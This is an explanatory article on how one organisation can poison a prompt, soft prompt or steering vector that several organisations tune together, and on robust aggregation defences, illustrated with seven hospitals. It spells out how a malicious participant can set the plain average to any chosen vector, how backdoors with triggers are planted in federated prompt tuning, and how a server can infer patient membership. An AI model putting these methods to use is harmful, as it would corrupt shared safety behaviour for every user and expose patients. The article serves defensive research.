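# Poisoning Shared Alignment Prompts When Several Organisations Tune Them Together

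## What organisations tune together, and how one of them can poison it

Much of what a deployed language model does depends on a small object that its operator adds to the trained model. The object may be a page of instructions, a short list of learned numbers placed before the user's question, or a vector added to the model's internal state. Several organisations can tune such an object together, each using its own data and submitting only a proposed change. Poisoning means that one of them submits a change meant to make the shared model behave harmfully for everyone. Joint tuning grew out of federated learning, in which many sites train one model without moving their data, as did most of the known attacks and defences.

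Suppose seven hospitals share a model that answers patients' questions. They jointly tune its instructions on when it must refuse, may answer with a warning, or must refer the patient to a doctor. One hospital has a large children's ward and has seen questions about children's doses handled badly. Another serves a rural district, where "see a doctor today" is poor advice for someone who lives three hours from the nearest doctor. The hospitals tune the instructions together because none has enough cases to get all the rules right alone.

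The seven hospitals in the example are invented, but a real project is similar. According to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*, from September 2026, the DataTools4Heart project is testing its platform on real clinical data at seven hospitals, in countries from Sweden to Romania. Patient records stay inside each hospital, and the software runs there. However, DataTools4Heart trains models, while the hospitals in the example tune only the prompt that governs the model.

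### What the hospitals share, and why

Pooling the records would be simpler, but *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists cost, privacy and regulation as the usual obstacles. Its classic example is medical records, which cover many patients in total but are scattered across health systems that cannot easily combine them.

The hospitals could instead each retrain the whole model and share the resulting weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, acknowledge that this usually performs best but call it impractical, because training and transmission take a lot of resources and it is unclear who would own the updated model. It is also often impossible, because many vendors offer a model only through an API, a connection that takes in text and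 returns text, so their customers never hold the weights.

So the hospitals share something much smaller, which can take one of three forms.

A **written prompt** is a set of instructions in ordinary language, placed before the user's input. It works with closed models reached through an API, and a clinician can read it. *FedPOB* (2025) describes how several parties can search together for the best written prompt for a closed model. The parties try candidate prompts, score the model's answers on their own tasks and learn from one another's results without exchanging raw data.

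A language model first turns every word or word fragment it receives into a vector. A **soft prompt** is a short list of vectors fed in at that point, with values that need not match any word. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model unchanged. *FedPrompt* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) used a soft prompt of 20 vectors in its experiments, and the participants transmitted about 0.01% of the numbers that full retraining would have required. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) compares 600 MB of traffic for a soft-prompt system with 40 GB for ordinary federated learning. However, nobody can read a soft prompt to see what it does.

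A **steering vector** acts further inside the model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to them to shift the model's behaviour. A common way to make one, described in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer shows some trait, then subtract one set of activations from the other. Contrasting harmful with harmless instructions in the same way gives a "refusal direction". *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that a single direction can control refusal, which is convenient for hospitals that want to tune this behaviour but also rather alarming.

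There seems to be no published study of organisations jointly tuning a steering vector. The closest work is *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), in which a single owner averages activation differences over its private examples and adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one example. Seven hospitals could compute such an average together with few changes to the method. The discussion below therefore treats joint steering vectors as a plausible case and uses evidence from soft prompts, which are also lists of numbers.

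### One round of federated tuning

Federated tuning proceeds in rounds, which a coordinator runs. The coordinator might be one of the hospitals, a vendor or a neutral body.

1. **Broadcast.** The coordinator sends the current shared artefact to all seven hospitals.
2. **Local tuning.** Each hospital tries the artefact on its own past questions, whose proper handling its clinicians know, and changes it to do better. For a soft prompt this is ordinary gradient descent: compute how the errors would change if each number moved slightly, move all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeat. For a written prompt, a language model can do the equivalent. In FedTextGrad, the method of Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, the model criticises its own answers and then rewrites the prompt to meet the criticism.
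3. **Submission.** Each hospital sends back its tuned version. The patient records stay put.
4. **Combination.** The coordinator applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the seven versions into one, and the next round begins.

Zhao and colleagues ran 20 such rounds with ten participants. The coordinator sees only the submissions. It cannot check whether a hospital derived its version from real cases, or from any cases, because that would require the records the arrangement exists to protect.

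When the contributions are vectors, the simplest aggregation rule is the plain average. Writing v₁ to v₇ for the seven submissions, the new artefact is

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₇) / 7.

Guo and colleagues give this as the usual choice, along with a version that weights each participant by how much data it holds, so a hospital with twice as many records gets twice the weight.

### How far one participant can move an average

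Suppose the seventh hospital is malicious and wants the shared artefact to equal some vector u of its own choosing. It submits

v₇ = 7u − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆).

In the average, the six honest submissions cancel out, 7u remains, and dividing by seven leaves exactly u. The attacker can choose any u. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every rule that adds up the contributions with fixed non-zero weights. Weighting by patient numbers therefore does not help, because the attacker can divide by its own weight where the formula above multiplies by seven.

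Suppose a single coordinate sets how readily the model refuses, with positive values making it more cautious and negative values less. The six honest hospitals submit values around 1 that sum to 6. The seventh wants the average to be −1, so it submits −13, and (6 − 13)/7 = −1.

The calculation assumes, as Blanchard and colleagues do, that the attacker knows what the others will submit. An attacker without that knowledge can guess the sum of the honest submissions, and if the guess is off by e, the average misses the attacker's target by only e/7. The guess may be close, because every participant starts the round from the same broadcast artefact and honest tuning may not change it much.

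The value −13 stands out among values near 1, but a malicious contribution is harder to spot when the coordinator has seven vectors, perhaps with thousands of coordinates each, from hospitals that also differ for honest reasons. If the coordinator knew which hospital was malicious, it could set that hospital's weight to zero, as Blanchard and colleagues remark. Robust aggregation is the study of rules that limit the damage without first identifying the malicious hospital.

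### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

Researchers call such a participant *Byzantine*. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about computer systems whose faulty components send conflicting information to different parts of the system. In the paper's analogy, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them may be traitors, who "may do anything they wish".

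A Byzantine participant is one that may submit anything, including contributions coordinated with other Byzantine participants. The definition does not depend on motive, so it includes both a hospital whose software exports corrupted data and one that an intruder controls. A guarantee against Byzantine participants is attractive because it covers every such case, but it holds only if there are no more than f of them. This limit, called the fault budget, is the largest number of Byzantine participants that the process is designed to withstand.

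Lamport and colleagues required that all loyal generals adopt the same plan, and that a few traitors be unable to make them adopt "a bad plan". A trustworthy coordinator meets the first requirement by sending every hospital the same artefact. Lamport and colleagues showed that without such a coordinator, and with messages that a traitor can falsify, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. They observed that the second requirement is hard to formalise because it requires a precise definition of a bad plan, which they did not attempt.

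"The Byzantine Generals Problem" can leave "bad" undefined because its generals choose only between attack and retreat, so a majority vote is enough. A few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and the paper argues that neither outcome can then be called bad. This argument partly applies to the hospitals. If three honest hospitals want the model to refuse questions about children's doses and three want it to answer with a warning, the malicious one can decide the matter, but three honest hospitals still support the resulting policy. The argument fails when the options are not fixed in advance. A hospital that writes an instruction or picks a vector can propose something that no honest hospital would have thought of, so a definition of "bad" becomes necessary.

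### Degradation, targeted harm and backdoors

What a malicious participant wants affects how likely anyone is to notice.

*General degradation* makes the shared artefact worse overall. The hospitals' model starts refusing harmless questions, or the tuning never settles because one participant keeps pulling the average away. Blanchard and colleagues were mainly concerned with this aim, and their theorem implies that a single Byzantine participant can stop the process from converging. The damage is real, but the hospitals will see it in their ordinary quality figures, probably within a round or two.

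*Targeted harm* changes one part of the model's behaviour for every user and leaves the rest alone. For example, the model might stop referring patients with chest pain to a doctor while handling everything else correctly. An average score over all topics could miss this, but a test set with enough questions about chest pain would reveal it.

Even that test may miss a *backdoor*, which causes harmful behaviour only on inputs that contain a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen. Ordinary performance stays intact. The chest-pain questions in the test set all get the right answer because none contains the trigger. Researchers therefore measure both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, the share of test cases on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, count the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen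 class.

The published evidence on whether backdoors work against jointly tuned soft prompts has changed. Zhao and colleagues (2022) did not get a high success rate, which they took as evidence of robustness. But their attacker only tampered with its own training data, and they acknowledged that a real one could do much more. In *SABRE-FL* (2025), with a quarter of the participants malicious and plain averaging, shared prompts for image classification took on the targeted behaviour with no loss of performance on clean data, although averaging diluted the effect compared with an attack on a single training site. In October 2026, *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues) reported an attack success rate of 90.36% in its main setting, with one malicious participant out of 20 and clean accuracy largely unchanged.

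These later results concern models that label images, where success means a wrong label. The percentage should not be applied to a hospital's refusal rules, which are a different kind of behaviour. I think a more modest point does carry over, which is that a participant with a twentieth of the votes can plant something that normal testing misses. The seven hospitals therefore have most reason to worry about an attacker who aims to plant a backdoor.

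### From vectors to sentences

For numeric vectors, the theory addresses the failure of the plain average. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes the currently accepted standard: the combined vector must stay within a bounded distance of the average of the honest vectors, whatever the Byzantine participants submit. The bound grows with honest disagreement, which is the spread among the honest contributions. An attacker therefore has more room when hospitals differ widely than when they nearly agree.

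That promise depends entirely on computing averages and distances. If the hospitals tune a written prompt instead, one might submit "refuse to give doses for children" and another "give the dose, with a warning". These instructions can't be averaged, and it is unclear what it would mean for a third to lie close to their midpoint. *Federated Customization of Large Models* calls the direct aggregation of written prompts "inappropriate" and turns to soft prompts. Chen and colleagues do combine texts, by joining them end to end or having a language model summarise them, but they judged Krum and the trimmed mean, two standard robust rules for vectors, "infeasible" for text.

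In the same passage, they suggested that methods that detect outliers might still work with suitable prompt design or with text embeddings, which are numeric vectors that represent texts so that software can compute distances between them. Embeddings make it possible to measure the distance between texts but not to average them, since the midpoint of two embeddings need not correspond to any sentence. A coordinator could also choose one of the submitted texts instead of merging them, or put individual clauses to a vote, as the generals did with attack and retreat. Each of these methods keeps only some of the structure that the proofs for numeric vectors depend on, so it is unclear which of robust aggregation's guarantees still hold when the contributions are sentences.

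## Deciding whom and what to defend against

Before the hospitals pick an aggregation rule, they have to decide how many of them might be malicious, whether they trust the coordinator, what the coordinator may read and what counts as harm. Security engineers call these assumptions a threat model. The choices constrain one another. For instance, a consortium that hides every contribution from the coordinator loses most ways of detecting a bad one.

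### Choosing the fault budget

Nobody can measure the right fault budget, f, so the hospitals have to assume a value based on how well they know one another and how good they think everyone's security is. A hospital that means to plant a backdoor may behave perfectly until the round in which it does so, and Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) point out in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that a process generally cannot tell whether it faces exactly f Byzantine participants or fewer.

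Underestimating the number of Byzantine participants can void an aggregation rule's guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that a rule can meet its guarantee for f Byzantine participants and still have unlimited error when there are f + 1. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the f highest and f lowest values for each coordinate and averages the rest. If f is set to 1 and two hospitals submit enormous values, it discards one and averages in the other.

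Setting f high as a precaution can shut out minority views even when everyone is honest. Suppose one coordinate controls how readily the model suggests alternatives to seeing a doctor the same day. Five hospitals submit 0 and two rural hospitals submit 1. A rule built for f = 2 must meet its guarantee even if the two rural hospitals are malicious. The five honest hospitals would then agree perfectly, and since the standard guarantee limits the error to a multiple of honest disagreement, the rule must return exactly 0. But if all seven hospitals are honest, their average is 2/7, and the rule still returns 0, so the two rural submissions have no effect on the result.

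The squared error here is (2/7)² = 4/49, while the average squared distance of the seven values from their mean is 10/49, which makes the error 2/5 of the honest disagreement. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove the general version. If b participants are actually malicious and b is at most f, no rule can guarantee a ratio below

f / (n − b − f).

With seven honest hospitals, this minimum rises from 1/6 at f = 1 to 2/5 at f = 2 and 3/4 at f = 3. The best rule in their paper is within a factor of 84 of the minimum, so the formula is a better guide to how the effect grows with f than to its actual size.

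The budget must also be below half of n. If three of six hospitals submit 0 and three submit 1, the submissions don't show which three are honest.

This makes small consortia hard to protect. With n = 3, one malicious member is a third of the membership, and defending against two is impossible. Defending against one is possible but difficult, since the formula gives a minimum of 1, compared with 1/5 when one of seven hospitals is malicious. Krum, which picks the submission closest to its neighbours, requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so it needs at least five participants to withstand one malicious member. If the two honest members of a trio disagree, the malicious one can side with either.

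### One organisation, several votes

All of this relies on counting participants, so it fails if one organisation can appear as several by using extra identities, which researchers call Sybils. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) gave one honest participant the examples of the digit 1 and gave two Sybils examples that mislabelled 1 as 7. The two Sybils had twice the honest participant's influence on the shared model because each identity counted equally.

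Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested the problem on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They divided one set of real patient records among ten simulated hospitals and added Sybils that trained on records with reversed outcomes. They scored the model by how often it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Taking the median of each coordinate kept the score at 0.883 with five Sybils, a third of all participants, but the score fell to 0.186 with ten, half of all participants, because the model had largely learned the reversed outcomes.

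Their remedy was to accept contributions only from hospitals with a credential from a licensing board or similar authority. This kept out every Sybil but did not stop credentialed hospitals from reversing their own outcomes. When the two largest did so, the score with a weighted average fell to 0.411 on average, while the median kept it at 0.893. The model was a small network rather than a prompt, but the same vote-counting problem arises with any jointly tuned vector. A consortium needs both an identity check, to stop one participant from posing as several, and a robust rule for combining contributions from the members it admits.

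A licence is still a weak test of independence. A company that owns three of the seven hospitals would hold three valid credentials, and one decision at its head office could make all three Byzantine. If four independent hospitals run the same vendor's tuning software, an intruder at the vendor could control all four. The hospitals should therefore give each owner one vote and base f on how many participants a single failure could affect. If that number is four out of seven, no aggregation rule will help, and they need to change the software arrangements first.

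### Trusting the coordinator or doing without one

With a trusted coordinator, the hospitals need only enough honest participants for their aggregation rule to work. But the fault budget does not cover the coordinator, so an intruder who controls it can replace the artefact with anything, regardless of what the seven hospitals submitted.

The hospitals could instead exchange contributions directly and each run the aggregation rule. They would then have to make sure that they all use the same seven contributions, which is difficult. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, exchange unsigned messages, and one of them may be malicious. A tells B "refuse", but C tells B that A said "answer". If C is lying, A is honest and B must record "refuse". Similarly, if C hears "answer" from A but B reports that A said "refuse", C must record "answer" in case B is lying. But if A is malicious and tells B "refuse"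 and C "answer", B and C receive exactly these messages, and the two honest hospitals end up with different records.

The argument extends to six hospitals with f = 2 by having a pair of hospitals play each part, and in general to any n up to 3f. This is why Lamport and colleagues' two-thirds condition requires n to be at least 3f + 1. In *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024) prove that without cryptographic signatures, even protocols that use randomness need this condition, unless the participants accept a fixed default. Liu and colleagues note that when the condition holds, participants can reproduce a trusted server among themselves with a protocol called Byzantine broadcast.

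Signatures relax the condition, because B can expose A by showing C the message that A signed. If messages also arrive within a known time, an honest majority is enough for unanimity validity, which means that if all honest participants submit the same value, the process chooses it. Constantinescu and colleagues explain that without a limit on delays, the requirement returns to 3f + 1. A hospital cannot wait for more than n − f messages, since f participants may never send any. With six hospitals and f = 2, one hospital may act on four messages and another on a different set of four. The two sets may have only two senders in common, and both could be malicious and send each hospital something different. With seven hospitals, any two sets of five share at least three senders, so at least one shared sender is honest.

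The table gives the largest fault budget that each arrangement allows. The figures for Krum assume a trusted coordinator.

| Participants | Honest majority | Krum | No coordinator, unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Seven hospitals that tune once a week could require signatures and treat anything more than a day late as missing. The honest-majority column would then be realistic for agreement.

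The hospitals could also keep a coordinator and check its work. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), participants receive authentication codes for the shared model through several intermediate servers and stop taking part if the codes differ. This catches a coordinator that sends hospitals different copies, but not one that sends them all the same bad copy. To catch that, the hospitals could sign their contributions, circulate all seven and rerun the aggregation rule themselves, but each hospital would then see what the others submitted.

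### What the coordinator may read

Hospitals have good reason to hide their contributions, because an update can reveal something about the records behind it. Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the sum of the contributions without seeing any of them. In the basic version described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of participants agrees on a random number. One participant adds it to its contribution, and the other subtracts it from its own.

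Suppose three hospitals hold the values 3, 5 and 4, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 to keep each result between 0 and 99. The first and second hospitals share the mask 40, the first and third share 71, and the second and third share 15. The first sends 3 + 40 + 71 = 114, which becomes 14. The second sends 5 − 40 + 15 = −20, which becomes 80. The third sends 4 − 71 − 15 = −82, which becomes 18. Each number looks random on its own, but they add up to 112, which becomes 12, the correct sum.

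Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation to protect submissions from a prying server, and they assumed that all participants follow the protocol. A malicious participant benefits from the secrecy. In the earlier refusal example, a coordinator that can read the submissions will notice the attacker's −13. Under secure aggregation, it sees only the total, −7, which it would also see if every hospital had submitted −1.

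Krum and the median need the individual values, so they do not fit a protocol that reveals only a sum. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) called it an open question which robust rules can work under secure aggregation, and *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still calls their compatibility unclear. As a compromise, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) proposes summing secretly within small groups, then applying a robust rule to the group results. This suits large federations better than small ones. For example, seven hospitals might form groups of two, two and three. Two malicious hospitals in different groups would then spoil two of the three results, so the largest possible fault budget falls from three to one.

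Secure aggregation also does not fully protect the hospitals from a malicious coordinator. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a server can send different versions of the model to different participants so that the sum exposes one participant's update. The attack works with any number of participants, even if the cryptography is perfect. Checking that every participant received the same copy therefore protects privacy as well as agreement.

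*Leveraging Soft Prompts for Privacy Attacks in Federated Prompt Tuning* (Nguyen, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) presents PromptMIA, an attack that exploits soft prompts to let a malicious server test whether a participant's data contains a particular record. For a hospital, that could reveal that a certain person had been a patient. The attack applies to systems where participants share a pool of soft prompts (20 in this case) and each input activates the few that match it best (four in this case). Participants train only the prompts that their data activates. The server alters the matching so that the target record would activate certain prompts, then checks whether those prompts come back changed.

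Nguyen and colleagues simulated 80 participants, ten per round, with three image models and four datasets. The server was right more than 90% of the time in the main tests, where guessing would give 50%, and at least about 80% of the time when each update covered 1,024 records. The attack also succeeded in a smaller test on text alone. Standard outlier detectors did poorly. One flagged all the altered entries, but only 27% of its flags were correct, and another found none. Adding noise to the inputs weakened the attack on large batches, but on one dataset the strongest setting cut the model's accuracy from 78% to 50%.

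PromptMIA depends on prompts being selected from a pool, so it would not work in this form if the hospitals shared a single soft prompt that is always active. With a pool, secure aggregation could hide which hospital held the record, though the sum might still reveal that one of them did. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that the best methods for combining prompt pools are not simple sums, and it is unclear how to keep each hospital's contribution secret when using them.

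Written prompts can't be summed, so a person or a language model has to read the texts. Votes are an exception, because a coordinator can count them secretly as numbers. But a clinician can read a written prompt before it leaves the hospital and delete anything that points to a patient, which nobody can do with the vectors of a soft prompt. The hospitals therefore have a fairly strong case for letting the coordinator read written prompts. The choice is harder for soft prompts and depends on whether the hospitals fear the coordinator more than one another.

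### Telling an attack from a minority's need

Even a coordinator that reads everything has to decide what to look for. According to *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021), a central difficulty in combining secure aggregation with robustness is telling whether an update deviates because its sender has different data or because its sender is malicious. In one federation that Tertulino and colleagues simulated, all the hospitals were honest, yet the share of patients who died ranged from 0.11% at one hospital to 10.5% at another.

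Defences can fail whether they penalise similar updates or unusual ones. Tertulino and colleagues also tested FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of participants whose updates resemble one another, on the theory that Sybils behave alike. When the Sybils added random noise to their updates, the honest hospitals' updates became the most alike. With five Sybils, FoolsGold had moved all the weight to them by round 26. Attackers can also evade rules that penalise outliers. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks whose updates look statistically plausible but still bias the result.

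For the seven hospitals, the problem is partly about values. Suppose the rural hospital proposes that patients who live more than two hours from a doctor should get a telephone consultation first. The other hospitals would send these patients to a doctor the same day. Another hospital proposes that the model stop referring patients with chest pain. Both rules are unusual, and each has one supporter. A clinician can see that the telephone rule meets a local need and that the chest-pain rule could kill someone. Counting a rule's supporters or measuring how much it differs from the other proposals would not reveal either fact.

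Before tuning starts, the hospitals should therefore define harm by its consequences for patients. They might agree on a few rules that no contribution may weaken, such as urgent referral for chest pain, and let members propose exceptions to other rules if they say which patients an exception covers and why. This won't settle every case. When the honest hospitals split evenly over questions about children's doses, neither side is attacking the other, and no aggregation rule can determine which side is right. The hospitals need a person or committee with the authority to decide, or permission to keep different local rules.

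### Four promises a process might make

Once the hospitals have made these choices, they can say what their process should guarantee. The guarantee could be identical copies, an honest origin, bounded malicious influence or acceptable behaviour, and these are easy to confuse.

*Identical copies* means that every hospital receives the same artefact, even if the attacker wrote it. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Validity of Consensus* that participants can satisfy agreement by always choosing the same predetermined value, whatever anyone proposes. Unanimity validity rules out the attacker's prompt only when the honest hospitals all submit exactly the same value, which is plausible for a choice between "refuse" and "answer" but very unlikely for a page of instructions. Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of agreeing on a room's temperature, where honest thermometers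 differ slightly, so the condition never applies and a malicious reading can be chosen.

*Honest origin*, or honest-input validity, means that an honest participant submitted the chosen value. Protocols cannot generally guarantee this when there are many possible values, as there are with text. Even when it holds, malicious participants may still have a lot of influence. If the honest hospitals submit quite different prompts, a malicious one may be able to tip the choice towards whichever suits it best. With vectors, honest origin at least limits the attacker to points that honest hospitals proposed, but those may be far apart. An honest hospital may also have copied a sentence in good faith from guidance that the malicious hospital published.

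*Bounded influence* means that malicious participants can move the result only so far from what the honest ones would have produced together. A model can meet this condition and still behave unacceptably, because a small change in a vector may have a large effect on a few inputs, and the honest result may not have been good enough anyway. One model that Tertulino and colleagues trained without any attack identified 1,839 of 2,360 deaths but raised 17,906 false alarms, and they warn that their results are not evidence of clinical readiness.

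*Acceptable behaviour* needs a standard that does not depend on who contributed what. Civit and colleagues describe a related idea from blockchains called external validity, under which participants may choose only a value that passes a fixed check, for example that nobody spends the same money twice. A computer can verify this completely. The hospitals' equivalent would be checking that the model handles patients' questions safely, but they can test this only on the questions they think to ask.

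## Combining soft prompts and steering vectors with robust averages

For soft prompts and steering vectors, the coordinator can replace the plain average with a robust rule. The main rules can be worked out by hand on one coordinate. Suppose five honest hospitals submit 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and two malicious hospitals each submit 10. The plain average of all seven is 25/7, or about 3.57, far above any honest value.

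### Median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the values and takes the middle one. Here the sorted values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10, 10, so the median is 1.1. It would still be 1.1 if the malicious hospitals had submitted 1,000,000 instead of 10.

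For the *trimmed mean*, which discards the f lowest and f highest values, let x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ be the sorted values. The result is

(x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f).

With f = 2, this drops 0.8, 0.9 and both tens. The average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is again 1.1.

If f is below n/2, the median and the trimmed mean both return a value within the honest range. If the median were above every honest value, then it and everything above it would be malicious, so at least half of the submissions would be malicious, which contradicts the limit on f. For the trimmed mean, any malicious value that survives trimming has at least f values on each side. The other f − 1 malicious hospitals cannot supply all the values on either side, so the surviving value lies between two honest ones. Only the trimmed mean needs f as a setting.

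Neither rule protects against a bias inside the honest range. If the malicious hospitals submit 1.2 instead of 10, the sorted list is 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, and both rules still return 1.1. The plain average would be 1.06, which is closer to the honest average. Attacks on robust rules mostly use this kind of bias, because a submission of 1.2 doesn't look suspicious.

Working coordinate by coordinate can also distort honest submissions. If three hospitals submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), although every hospital wanted some change.

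### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole vectors and returns one of the submissions unaltered. The coordinator computes a score for each submission vᵢ,

score(i) = sum of ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 submissions vⱼ nearest to vᵢ,

and returns the submission with the lowest score. The notation ‖·‖ means ordinary straight-line length. Blanchard and colleagues first considered a simpler rule that picks the submission closest to all the others. Two colluding participants can defeat that rule, because one can shift the centre of the whole group to wherever the other sits. Krum ignores distant submissions for this reason.

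With seven hospitals and f = 2, Krum scores each submission using its three nearest neighbours. When the malicious values are 10, the submissions 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, 0.06, and Krum returns whichever comes first on the coordinator's list. When the malicious values are 1.2, the three submissions of 1.2 are one another's nearest neighbours and score 0.01 each. The next lowest score is 0.03, for 1.1, so Krum returns 1.2, which is twice as far from the honest average as the median is.

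The original proof requires n to exceed 2f + 2. It also assumes that honest submissions are independent draws from the same distribution and vary little compared with the gradient, the list of slopes that gradient descent follows. For seven hospitals with f = 2, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than 7.3 times as long as an honest submission's typical distance from it. With f = 1, the figure is 4.2. The gradient shrinks as tuning approaches its goal, so the condition eventually fails if honest submissions keep varying by the same amount.

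MultiKrum averages the m submissions with the lowest scores. Practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles and colleagues did in 2026. They score each submission using one more neighbour than Blanchard and colleagues did. With that change, Krum returns 1.1 in the example where the malicious values are 1.2. MultiKrum with m = 5 returns 1.14 in that example, and exactly 1.0 when the malicious values are 10.

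### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submissions. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, define it as the vector z that minimises

α₁‖z − v₁‖ + α₂‖z − v₂‖ + … + αₙ‖z − vₙ‖,

where αₖ is the weight of participant k. On a single coordinate with equal weights, this is the ordinary median, 1.1 in both versions of the example. In several dimensions it considers the whole vector at once. A submission's pull on the plain average grows with its distance, but its pull on the geometric median is the same however far away it is.

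No simple formula gives the answer, so the coordinator approximates it in steps. It starts from a first guess, such as the average, divides each submission's weight by its distance from the guess, and takes the weighted average as the next guess. After a few repetitions, the guess barely changes.

The rule withstands malicious participants as long as they hold less than half of the total weight. If their share of the weight is θ and z is any reference point, the geometric median is at most

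2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)

times as far from z as the farthest honest submission is. This factor is 3.3 when two of seven equally weighted hospitals are malicious. If the hospitals weight votes by patient numbers and a single malicious hospital has 40% of the patients, the factor is 6, and if it has half of them the guarantee disappears. Equal weights are therefore safer for a consortium whose members differ a lot in size.

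Each step is only a weighted average, so the hospitals can compute the geometric median through secure aggregation without showing the coordinator their submissions. Pillutla and colleagues say this takes three times as much communication as a plain average. It partly reconciles privacy with robustness, but under a weaker threat model. A malicious hospital may submit any vector it likes, but it must follow the protocol honestly during the averaging. Pillutla and colleagues state that no rule built from secure averages can withstand a participant that also cheats during the averaging.

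### Mixing submissions before combining them

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a step called nearest-neighbour mixing before the coordinator applies the median, Krum or another aggregation rule. This step replaces each submission with the average of the n − f submissions closest to it, including itself.

When the malicious values are 10, each honest hospital's five nearest values are the five honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest value with their average, 1.0. Each 10 becomes the average of 10, 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which is 4.66. The median of the mixed values is 1.0, the exact honest average. When the malicious values are 1.2, four of the seven mixed values are 1.14, so the median is also 1.14. Mixing makes the median slightly worse in this case but improves on the 1.2 that the original Krum returned.

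Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. The honest workers held very different proportions of each digit. The researchers ran five attacks against each aggregation rule and recorded the best accuracy that training reached under each attack. Mixing raised the worst-case accuracy from 10% to 70% for Krum, from 19% to 75% for the coordinate-wise median, from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean and from 58% to 75% for the geometric median. Training with no malicious workers reached 98%, which is 19 percentage points higher than the best defence achieved under its worst attack.

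### A common measure of robustness

Allouah and colleagues also proposed the exact definition behind the standard guarantee, which makes the rules comparable. Let S be any set of n − f submissions and x̄ their average. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of submissions and every choice of S,

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the submissions in S).

The definition covers every S because the coordinator does not know which submissions are honest. It requires the squared distance between the result and the honest average to be at most κ times the honest submissions' average squared distance from that average, so a smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee.

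In the example, the honest spread is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/5 = 0.02. When the malicious hospitals submit 1.2, the squared error is 0.01 (half the spread) for the median and 0.04 (twice the spread) for the original Krum.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is the earlier minimum, f/(n − b − f), when the number of malicious participants b equals f. For seven hospitals with f = 2, this minimum is 2/3.

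The table shows each rule's result on the example coordinate and an upper limit on κ for seven participants with f = 2. The Krum and MultiKrum figures use Bareilles and colleagues' scoring and limits, and the other limits come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | Malicious values of 10 | Malicious values of 1.2 | Proven limit on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.57 | 1.06 | none |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
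| MultiKrum, m = 5 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Mixing, then geometric median | 1.0 | 1.14 | 38.8 |

The coordinate-wise median gives the same results as the geometric median here, and its κ has the same form apart from a constant.

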